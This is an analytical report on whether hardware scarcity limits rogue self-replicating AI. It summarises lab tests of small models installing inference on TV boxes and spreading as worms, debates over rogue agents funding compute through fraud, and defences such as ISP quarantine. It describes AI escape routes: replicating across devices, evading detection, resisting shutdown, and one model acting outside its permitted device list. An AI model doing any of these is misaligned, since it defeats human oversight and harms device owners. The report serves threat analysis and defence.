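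An open-weight model can still be very large. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on Epoch's index in May 2026, needs 500 gigabytes for its weights alone, so it can run on a rack of accelerators but not on a laptop. The four-month gap between closed and open models therefore shows how soon a level of ability becomes public. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is closer to how soon that ability reaches a single home machine, but the estimate is more than a year old and the lag may have changed since.

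In the Palisade experiment, which tested replication itself, Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025. This suggests that a model small enough to run on one accelerator had roughly matched leading models from a few months earlier on this task too. The comparison is rough because Claude had to install a much larger model, so it doesn't show that Qwen was better overall.

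Open models are also getting better at breaking into software. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using fixes that had not yet reached users. The test provides little evidence about what such a model could do on a small machine.

### Fewer copies, slower copies or less capable ones

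Scarce hardware limits the number of copies of a given model. Suppose a rogue AI obtained 30,000 H100s, about 1% of the computing power in the last row of the ownership table. The table below shows how many complete sets of weights those H100s could hold.

| Model | H100s needed for one set of weights | Sets on 30,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 1 | 30,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 7 | About 4,300 |
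| 5 trillion parameters, one byte each | 63 | About 480 |

There would be far fewer copies of the larger models, and each copy would need its chips close together. But one copy can run many sessions at once, each on a different task, as happens when an AI company serves its customers. Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply that one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can run about 300 sessions with very long texts, or about 12,000 with short ones, at 35 tokens per second each. A hijacked rack would probably do worse, because these rates are for well-tuned systems. Still, a few hundred copies of a large model might amount to many thousands of agents, so counting copies could greatly understate how much work a rogue AI could do.

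The choice of model also changes the total across the whole industry. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the accelerators that memory supplies would allow companies to build from 2025 to 2027. For the most capable models, its range equals the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, or roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running day and night. With a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. A thousandth of that hardware would support tens of thousands of the most capable agents at the low end of the range, or nearly two million cheaper ones.

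A model can often run without an accelerator, but slowly. To produce each token for a single session, a model like Qwen3.6-27B has to read all 54 gigabytes of its weights from memory. A chip in a GB200 system reads about 8,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read the weights almost 150 times a second. An ordinary desktop computer reads roughly 100 gigabytes per second and would produce about two tokens in that time. If a copy spends most of its time running the model when it tries to infect another machine, the desktop copy makes perhaps an eightieth as many attempts in the same period. That gives owners far longer to clean the machine before it infects another.

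A smaller model avoids much of this loss of speed but is usually less capable, so it fails more often at the long sequence of steps that replication requires. Hardware therefore firmly limits how far very large models can spread, while smaller models involve a trade-off between the number of copies, their speed and their skill.

How long the limited supply of large accelerators protects against spread depends on whether the skill needed to spread stays fixed. If it does, small models will eventually reach it, and the supply of large accelerators will stop mattering much. If defenders use the strongest models to find and fix flaws, the skill needed will rise too, and a small model that matches last year's best may face networks that defenders have already repaired using this year's best. Many machines would miss those repairs, judging by how slowly owners patched against Code Red and Conficker.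 These neglected machines are mostly old and weak, so the machines that are easiest to enter would also be the least able to run the model.

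## Laboratory tests of small models on cheap devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested this trade-off for small models, to find out whether a model of up to 30 billion parameters could set itself up on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, and keep spreading from one to the next. Experiments by Guan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues had hardly varied the hardware, so this study is the most direct evidence on whether hardware differences would stop a self-copying AI.

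The study had three main parts, and no single model did everything that replication requires. Part of the table comes from *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code that lists what each model did.

| Experiment | Who did the installing | Model installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1-8B | Worked on eight types |
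| Fifteen television boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Eight emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1-8B | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### Nine types of hardware

Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to install and configure the software that the slightly smaller Llama 3.1-8B needs to run on a given device. The devices accepted commands without a password, so Qwen did not need to break in. The study used both real and simulated hardware, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026).

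If the nine device types were equally common, a program that works on only one would have an effective share of 11%, and under the growth model it would take nine times as long to double as it would if every device were of that type. A program that works on eight would have a share of 89% and take only an eighth longer. Hardware differences that would greatly slow a fixed program would therefore slow the tested model very little. However, nine types is a small sample, and the result shows that the model could get inference running on eight of them, but not that it could do so reliably.

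Nolan reports that set-up succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation of copies. When copies could leave notes for later ones, the rate rose to as high as 84%. An increase from 45% to 84% would cut the average number of attempts per success from 2.2 to 1.2, which would nearly halve the time needed if failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

The notes may matter more than the 45% or 84% figures for judging the effect of device diversity. If one copy can record how it dealt with a type of device, later copies don't have to work it out again, so the extra work that variety creates depends on the number of designs rather than the number of devices. Mirai's operators similarly had to compile their program only once for each type of processor. But some of the improvement may have come from learning about the task in general, which would have helped on identical devices too.

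Zhou and Freeman also gave Qwen3.5-9B a much stronger adviser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but Red Code reports that this made no measurable difference. Perhaps the small model's plans were already roughly right and its mistakes came in carrying them out, as happened in two-thirds of the failed takeovers by the worm that Guan and colleagues built. If so, cutting off a small replicator's access to large commercial models would not slow it much at this step, though one pairing of models is weak evidence for that.

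### Fifteen boxes for one model

The researchers next showed that enough cheap devices working together can run a larger model. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 apiece. They used the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Its weights take up 13 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, which is too much for a single box, so each box ran one piece of the model.

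At 0.39 tokens per second, the boxes produced one token every 2.6 seconds. A 500-word page is roughly 670 tokens, so it would take about 29 minutes. In a full day, the boxes could produce about 50 pages.

That is very slow for an AI agent, which has to write out its plans and commands and read the results. A long task might involve 128,000 tokens. If the model had to write them all, the boxes would need almost four days, while a data-centre system producing 35 tokens per second would need about an hour. Real tasks would go somewhat faster, because much of the text is material the agent reads, and models read faster than they write. But this version of Gemma 4 uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, and a model that used all of them would presumably be even slower.

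A model small enough to fit on one device avoids the delays of passing work between boxes. Saxton tried this with a 1-billion-parameter model on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that was already controlling the lights at home. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, 33 times as fast as the fifteen boxes, without interrupting the computer's normal work. But it passed only six of eight simple checks. When asked to switch on a garage light, it issued the command even though the light was not on its list of permitted devices. A 4-billion-parameter version would have left too little memory for the computer's normal work.

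This was one evening's test on one machine, but it shows how much a model has to shrink to fit unnoticed on a single cheap device. Even Qwen3.5-9B takes up 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, slightly more than the entire memory of a television box.

### A chain of eight devices

In the third experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to each and get a model running there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence, though the smaller ones managed individual steps.

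Five trials are very few. Four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

GLM-5.2 installed the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B rather than a copy of itself. Llama 3.1-8B probably could not have continued the chain alone, because newer models of similar size failed to complete it. GLM-5.2 is too large to run on a television box, so on a network of real boxes it would have to run on other hardware, whose owner could switch it off. The experiment is evidence that a fairly strong model can manage a long sequence of installations, but it reveals little about the effect of hardware differences, because all eight machines imitated the same general kind of device.

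Critics concentrated on how easy the researchers had made the task. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that they had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux and chief executive of the software company CIQ, was harsher. Kurtzer wrote that the researchers had set the test up to succeed and that it still did not show what the headline claimed, Nolan reports, and made three specific complaints:

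- The researchers explicitly told the programs to spread. This is true, but it concerns whether a model would try to replicate, which the study did not set out to test.
- The researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs. This is more serious, because a rogue copy would have to start its successor without such help.
- The target machines required no password. On most computers this would make the result meaningless as a measure of entry. It is less unrealistic for television boxes, since many of the two million devices that Kimwolf infected required no password either.

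Even for those boxes, the test did not cover how hard they are to reach, because the eight machines shared a network and the worm did not have to get past a home router.

Press coverage was also cautious. The Ars Technica report that Slashdot quoted said the experiment had revealed "significant challenges" in building such a replicator. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the threat "less novel than it seems". Part of it is familiar, because worms have spread through cheap devices since Mirai. But a program that could work out how to run on a device nobody had prepared it for would be new, and the hardware test is evidence that a small model can already do some of this.

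### Slow copies with little computing power

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to spread slowly. Red Code gives their estimates as 28 to 51 hours to prepare new devices with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

Slow inference could explain most of that delay. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma 4 would write about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours and 210,000 in 150 hours, which are plausible amounts for a long and error-prone task. If so, the program would spread faster on better hardware. An ordinary desktop computer producing two tokens per second would finish the same work in about a fifth of the time.

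Growing from one copy to two million takes 21 doublings. If every copy kept making new ones at the estimated rates, this would take about 25 to 45 days with the smaller model and 62 to 131 days with the larger one. Failed attempts, a shortage of targets and any removal of copies would make it take longer.

Two million devices would still have very little computing power between them. Stanciuc reports the researchers' estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf would match about 40 Nvidia H100s, or one chip for every 50,000 devices. Forty H100s fit in five ordinary data-centre servers and make up about two millionths of the world's AI computing power. At $2 an hour each, anyone could rent all 40 for $80 an hour.

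The test with the television boxes provides a rough check on the estimate of 40 H100s. Two million boxes in groups of fifteen could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, which together would generate 52,000 tokens per second, or 1,300 for each H100. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a far larger model running on newer chips, imply between 150 and 5,800 tokens per second per chip, depending on the length of the texts, so the estimate is at least plausible.

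The number of copies can be a very misleading measure of what a rogue AI could do. In an outbreak with 133,000 copies, each copy would need half an hour to write a page, and all of them together would do about as much thinking as a small company could with five servers. The copies could divide up work that splits into independent pieces, such as trying many targets at once, but they could not combine to solve one hard problem quickly. Each step in a chain of reasoning has to wait for the one before, and running more copies of a mediocre model does not make it more capable.

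Some kinds of harm need hardly any AI computing power. Kimwolf flooded websites with traffic using only its victims' internet connections, and two million devices with a small model on them could do the same. A slow network could also matter because it is hard to remove. If copies survived on neglected boxes for years, as Conficker did on old computers, they could wait for better hardware or use stolen money to rent it. This is speculative, and a model too weak to plan well might never manage it. But the possibility means that low computing power limits what the copies can do at a given moment more than what they might eventually do.

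### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 at this kind of replication by the end of 2026, and that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". They based the date on how quickly small, freely available models had improved, and they state that the forecast depends on that trend continuing.

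Small models that can do each step but fail at the whole sequence may be closer to succeeding than their results suggest, because success at a long task can rise suddenly. If a model's success rate on each of ten steps rises from 90% to 97%, for example, its chance of finishing all ten rises from 35% to 74%. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Palisade experiment had already completed the sequence, copying itself across four countries, but it ran on data-centre accelerators, where getting a model to run is easier than on a television box.

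The success rate that small models are supposed to match is uncertain. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts has a 19% chance of succeeding in at least four out of five. If GLM-5.2's true success rate is near 50%, a small model could match it sooner than the trend implies, but matching it would also be less significant.

More importantly, the forecast is about a simplified test. Matching GLM-5.2 would show that a small model can install software on a series of unlocked machines. To spread outside the laboratory, the model would also have to get into locked machines, and do all of this at the speed of the devices it had infected. A few mistakes that would delay a data-centre model by minutes could delay a model running on fifteen television boxes by a day.

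The forecast's deadline is only weeks away. Open models have continued to improve since October. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3 had built attacks on Firefox, which shows progress at entry, the step that the Anthropic researchers had made trivial. However, GLM 5.3 is not a small model, and breaking into a browser is a different task from setting up inference on a cheap device. The result supports the forecast's assumption of rapid progress but does not test the forecast itself.

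### What internet providers could do

A program that takes a day or more to copy itself gives defenders far more time than Slammer or Mirai did. The researchers propose relying mainly on internet providers, which can see traffic that the owner of a television box never looks at. The main idea, as Stanciuc describes it, is that a spreading model would send large files between devices that do not normally communicate, so providers could detect it and quarantine the infected customers.

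The signal ought to be fairly clear. A television box mostly receives data, so sending several gigabytes to a stranger's home would be unusual. At 10 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, sending 4.5 gigabytes takes an hour. The signal would be weaker if each new copy downloaded its weights from a public site instead. Providers also can't see transfers between two devices in the same home.

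Red Code lists further measures, including watching for unauthorised software and for household devices that run AI models for long periods. Defenders could also set up decoy devices to capture copies of the program for study. Manufacturers could ship devices with stronger default security, which would reduce the number of susceptible devices before any outbreak.

Quarantine works even if the customer does nothing, unlike the warnings that many Conficker victims ignored. In the growth model, the outbreak shrinks if providers isolate the average infected device before it has made one new copy. Providers would have about one to two days with Qwen3.5-9B's estimated times, and three to six days with Gemma 4's. An automatic system could plausibly meet either deadline, but Mirai, with a published doubling time of about 75 minutes, would have left very little time.

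The harder problem is getting enough providers to take part. Suppose half of them isolate infected devices within hours and the other half never do. The outbreak would fade on the first group's networks but continue on the second's, and it would keep sending copies back to the first. Its maximum size would roughly halve, but it would not die out. Mirai similarly shrank on some networks while it grew on others during its decline.

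## What threat analysts conclude about limits on rogue replication

If a program runs on hijacked devices and takes days to double its number of copies, internet providers have time to act. Some analysts doubt that a rogue AI would need hijacked devices. Most of the judgements below predate the experiments of 2026 and are based on past attacks, rough calculations and guesses about how governments and companies would respond.

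### Copies that pay for their hardware

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities of AI models, published an analysis of rogue replication. METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do as much work as thousands or millions of people. It based this conclusion on arguments and estimates, and did not test whether any model could do this.

The argument is mainly that rogue agents could earn enough money to buy or rent accelerators. METR estimated, for example, that a 5% share of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By paying for machines, the agents could reach them, get into them and run on them, so differences between computers would matter little and only the agents' survival would remain uncertain. The fraud itself would hardly depend on which computers the victims use, because it works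 by deceiving people.

The table shows what $200 million a year would buy at $2 per H100 per hour, the price Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave. It leaves out every other expense.

| Model | H100s per copy | Yearly rent per copy | Copies for $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 1 | About $17,500 | About 11,400 |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 7 | About $123,000 | About 1,600 |
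| 5 trillion parameters, one byte each | 63 | About $1.1 million | About 180 |

An agent running nonstop works about as many hours a week as four full-time employees, so 11,400 agents would work as many hours as nearly 50,000 people. This budget would easily cover thousands of human-equivalents if the model works as quickly and as well as a person, but a 27-billion-parameter model may not. A million human-equivalents would cost about $4 billion a year at one agent per chip. Running many sessions on each copy could greatly reduce that cost, but the upper end of METR's range still looks much harder to reach than the lower end.

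Segerie had made a simpler version of the argument in May 2024, in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. An AI that reliably earns more than its accelerator costs can save up for another copy. If the accelerator costs $1 an hour, as in Segerie's example, and starting a new copy takes a month's rent in advance ($720), a copy that earns $2 an hour can save enough in 30 days, and one that earns $1.10 an hour needs 300 days. A copy that earns 90 cents an hour can't pay its own rent. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off at some point, but thought the survivors might resemble an endemic virus.

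A commenter on the forum where Segerie posted this argued that the profit would disappear, because companies can run the same models under human management and sell the same services. Competition would push the price of AI work down, or the price of computing power up, until the work earned no more than it cost. This is a good objection for honest work. It applies less to fraud, although criminals with their own AI agents would presumably compete for the same victims.

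The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who took the sceptical side in the same discussion, thought the crimes would be hard to stop but the purchases relatively easy. Ngo also expected rogue agents to face more difficulty as they grew, because a larger operation is easier to detect and has to fool the police as well as its suppliers.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could easily control the purchases, since they would have to police everybody who buys or rents an ordinary server with eight H100s. Another participant reported renting three such servers the week before without any identity check. One person's experience in 2024 is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how cloud companies check their customers now.

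METR researcher Wijk also thought that shutting down every rogue operation "might be quite tough" (*All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*). Nobody tracks most of the world's accelerators, and if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might not. Wijk also suggested that a rogue population might split into dozens or hundreds of groups with different security practices, and pointed out that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks. This diversity would protect the rogue AI, because if all the groups hid in the same way, investigators who found one could find the rest. Geer and colleagues saw the same weakness in a Windows monoculture.

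But Wijk conceded to Ngo that the world could probably shut rogue agents out of most of the supply of accelerators, and that the agents' position would worsen as sellers became more careful. Wijk did not claim that they could obtain even 5% of the total. The two therefore agreed that defenders could limit the size of a rogue population that covers its own costs. They disagreed about how easily defenders could eliminate it. METR's later analysis is not independent support for Wijk's side, since Wijk worked there.

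Greenblatt also raised the possibility that an AI could cause serious problems with the access its own developer gives it. METR has since studied this case in its 2026 work on rogue deployments inside AI companies, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Landmark new METR report*. In such a deployment, a model would start unauthorised copies on its developer's machines. Those machines already have the right chips and software, so differences between computers would not be an obstacle, but the developer owns the machines and can switch them off.

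### How large a dangerous model has to be

Rented hardware is easiest to watch when a model needs a lot of it. In reply to a question from Greenblatt, Wijk worked out whether a very large model could run on ordinary servers without the especially fast connections of an AI data centre. Wijk's example was a 10,000-gigabyte model spread over 20 servers, each with eight H100s, which have 12,800 gigabytes of memory in total. Each token requires sending about 32 kilobytes from one server to the next, so a connection of one gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens per second. Wijk halved this figure to be realistic and found that the chips would then run at 20% to 25% of their capacity. Wijk concluded that this "probably works but not obviously".

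At $2 an hour per chip, the 160 accelerators would cost $320 an hour, or $2.8 million a year. An AI start-up could plausibly place an order of that size. If Wijk's estimate is right, the hardware needed to run even a model twice the size of the largest in the table would not stand out on its own. The estimate would not hold for slower connections or a model of a different design.

Another forum participant tried to work out the minimum hardware a copy would need from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a leading company can run about a million copies of its model on 15% of the world's AI computing power. Each copy's share is between one and two ten-millionths of the world total, or about three H100s at the end-of-2025 count, and a great many servers are at least that large. But this calculation understates what an escaped copy would need, because copies in the same data centre share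 one set of weights, while an escaped copy has to take a complete set with it. The weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model fill 63 H100s even if the model runs only one session.

The same participant suggested that an AI might try only the least secure 0.1% of suitable servers and hope never to be caught. This point still holds after the correction. Outside the largest owners and the specialist cloud companies, there are perhaps 400,000 servers with data-centre accelerators, and 0.1% of them is 400. Uneven maintenance helps an intruder even if the average server is well defended, but only if the intruder can find the neglected ones.

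To get more computing power than the AI companies, a rogue AI would have to take over their data centres, because most machines on the internet have very little computing power. Another participant in the 2024 discussion guessed that a skilled intruder might take over more than 90% of the internet and end up with more computing power than the companies. But at the rate Zhou and Freeman estimated for Kimwolf, a billion hijacked devices would match about 20,000 H100s, a thousandth of the world's AI computing power. If the average machine were ten times as powerful as a television box, the share would be 1%.

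Ngo's other main argument is that this shortage would make rogue copies fall behind. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with far less hardware. The $200 million budget above pays for 11,400 H100s, while Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million, more than 400 times as many.

One reply was that an AI good at hacking could steal the companies' progress. Rogue agents might not need to steal it, since they could download better open-weight models as they appeared. The best of these trail the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's index. But a new model may not share the agents' aims or may refuse to help them.

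Greenblatt accepted that falling behind was probably a problem for rogue agents. He worried mainly about a world that had decided to slow AI development, because rogue agents would ignore the slowdown and might catch up. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could also restrict rogue agents. Greenblatt thought that cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies, and guessed that powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown effort 20% less likely to work. Neither offered data, and relevant data may not exist.

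They also disagreed about how strongly the ability to replicate indicates danger. Ngo called it a low bar, because most people could manage the tasks needed to buy computing power, and thought the more plausible threats involve hacking at or above expert level. Greenblatt guessed that replication requires the skills of a decent software engineer. Wijk agreed with Ngo that replication alone would not let an AI do significant damage, and did not think a disaster caused by fairly dumb agents copying themselves should be a main concern. Even Segerie expected early versions to be easy enough to stop, but feared the next generation.

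### Worms that carry no model

An AI could cause a large outbreak without copying itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines a case in which people use AI to help write a conventional worm that destroys or encrypts data. Such a worm contains no model, so it can run on machines with little memory and no accelerator. A rogue AI as skilled as the human attackers in this scenario would face the same technical obstacles.

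Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argue that the hard part is developing what they call an elite exploit, an attack that spreads without any action by the user, gives the intruder extensive control and works against widely used software. Their best evidence is the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Other attackers had used them in both worms within two months, so the rest of the work apparently did not take long.

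Software diversity limits a worm's spread because a worm with one exploit can enter only unpatched machines that run the flawed product. This limited how many machines Slammer and Witty could infect. Halstead and Righetti focus on "widely used" software, so they assume a large number of exposed machines from the start. If AI made elite exploits cheap to develop, each worm would still face this limit, but attackers could produce more worms for more products.

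WannaCry caused an estimated $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives a similar total of more than $14 billion for the two. NotPetya did most of the damage even though it spread mainly inside the networks it had entered, so limiting the number of machines a rogue AI can copy itself to would not necessarily limit the harm it causes.

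Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst plausible versions of the WannaCry and NotPetya worms would have cost about $100 billion. WannaCry had a kill switch, and NotPetya's creators designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. Both limits came from the attackers' choices or mistakes, and another attacker could leave them out.

To estimate the future risk, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions). Respondents compared a scenario in which AI stopped improving with one in which anyone could download leading models without safeguards, and access to those models let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

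In the second situation, the median estimated chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a simple model based on attackers' abilities, willingness to attack and the likely damage. In that model, the first major worm alone increased damage by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

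Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey. Because they had all received an earlier version of the report, their agreement about the order of magnitude is weaker evidence than if they had started from different material. They disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are.

Survey respondents also considered giving trusted defenders access to a new model four months before its public release. The median respondent expected this to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be long enough. The slow patching against Conficker supports their doubt.

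The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level of skill in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now regard both dates as conservative, because AI exploit development improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. They did not think AI had met their standard, since Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 built attacks on Firefox, but browser attacks normally need the user to open a web page, so they would not count as elite exploits.

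### Whether defenders remove copies faster than they spread

Sceptics argue that network defences would limit a self-copying model even if every machine could be infected. Well-run organisations segment their networks, monitor traffic and logins, and disconnect or reinstall machines that behave oddly. The model has to get past these defences for every new copy, while moving gigabytes of weights and keeping processors busy. The worm that Guan and colleagues built needed about four days per copy with nobody trying to stop it.

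Defenders also need to catch only one copy to study it and tell everyone else what to look for. If each new copy had a 5% chance of attracting attention, the chance of a hundred copies all going unnoticed would be 0.6%. In the worm test, the worm met no opposition and ran its model on computing power that the researchers supplied. From a defender's point of view, it was therefore premature for Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to introduce the test to newsletter readers with the words "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here".

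Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, respond to the objection that an AI would be too large and noisy to hide, in a paper on autonomous cyber-weapons that a state builds and then loses control of. In several breaches they cite, including those at the insurer Anthem and the telephone company AT&T, intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. Monitoring is patchy even in well-funded networks, and uneven across the world. They add that recent malware tends to install its full program only on machines with enough resources and to leave a tiny program on the rest. An AI that did this would need to move its weights much less often than the sceptics assume.

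The breaches are good evidence that large transfers can escape notice, but weaker evidence about a model that stays and keeps running, because a data thief can leave once the files are out. Dubber and Lazar conceded that spreading one model over distant machines limits its speed and stealth, but they called these limits engineering hurdles and expected a well-resourced state to overcome them within a few years. In Anthropic's later test, fifteen television boxes produced output very slowly, which gives some idea of how much progress is still needed, at least on the cheapest hardware.

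Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different networks in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy on a well-defended network produces an average of half a new copy before somebody removes it, while a copy on a neglected network produces five. If 90% of copies land on well-defended networks, the overall average is 0.95 and the outbreak dies out. If only 80% do, the average is 1.4 and the outbreak grows. A program that could recognise neglected networks and keep to them would average five new copies per copy, however good the defences were elsewhere.

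Neglected networks seldom contain data-centre accelerators, so choosing them helps a small model much more than a large one. A copy of a large model would have to break into the machines that owners watch most closely, or pay to use them. The sceptics' case therefore seems strong for large models that break in, and weaker for small ones on home devices. Dubber and Lazar recommend segmentation, and say that many operators have put it off because it is costly and complex or because they trust their existing safeguards too much.

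A shrinking outbreak may still be hard to eliminate. Segerie argued that a rogue AI needs to persist in only one place to spread again, and Dubber and Lazar argued that defenders can't be certain of success until they have found every fragment. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, assessed more drastic measures, including shutting down the internet and damaging electronics with the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. A shutdown could slow a rogue AI's spread but would severely disrupt society, and it would probably not be fully effective because the internet has so many alternative routes. The effect of a pulse is highly uncertain, partly because shielding varies so much from place to place, and that variation would also help the rogue AI.

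Ngo and Segerie disagree most about whether a small surviving population would matter. Ngo was more concerned about the millions of possibly misaligned models that people will deliberately put to work, some on very sensitive tasks. Segerie expected natural selection to make the survivors more dangerous, because copies better at hiding and resisting shutdown would leave more successors. For an AI able to adapt fully in this way, Segerie put the probability of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%, a personal estimate not based on any calculation.

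Selection works only if copies differ in ways that their successors inherit. Copies that all install the same downloaded weights would differ mainly in their notes and in the program around the model, so selection would have less variation to act on. That program could still change, since some copies of the worm that Guan and colleagues tested rewrote their own code within a week.
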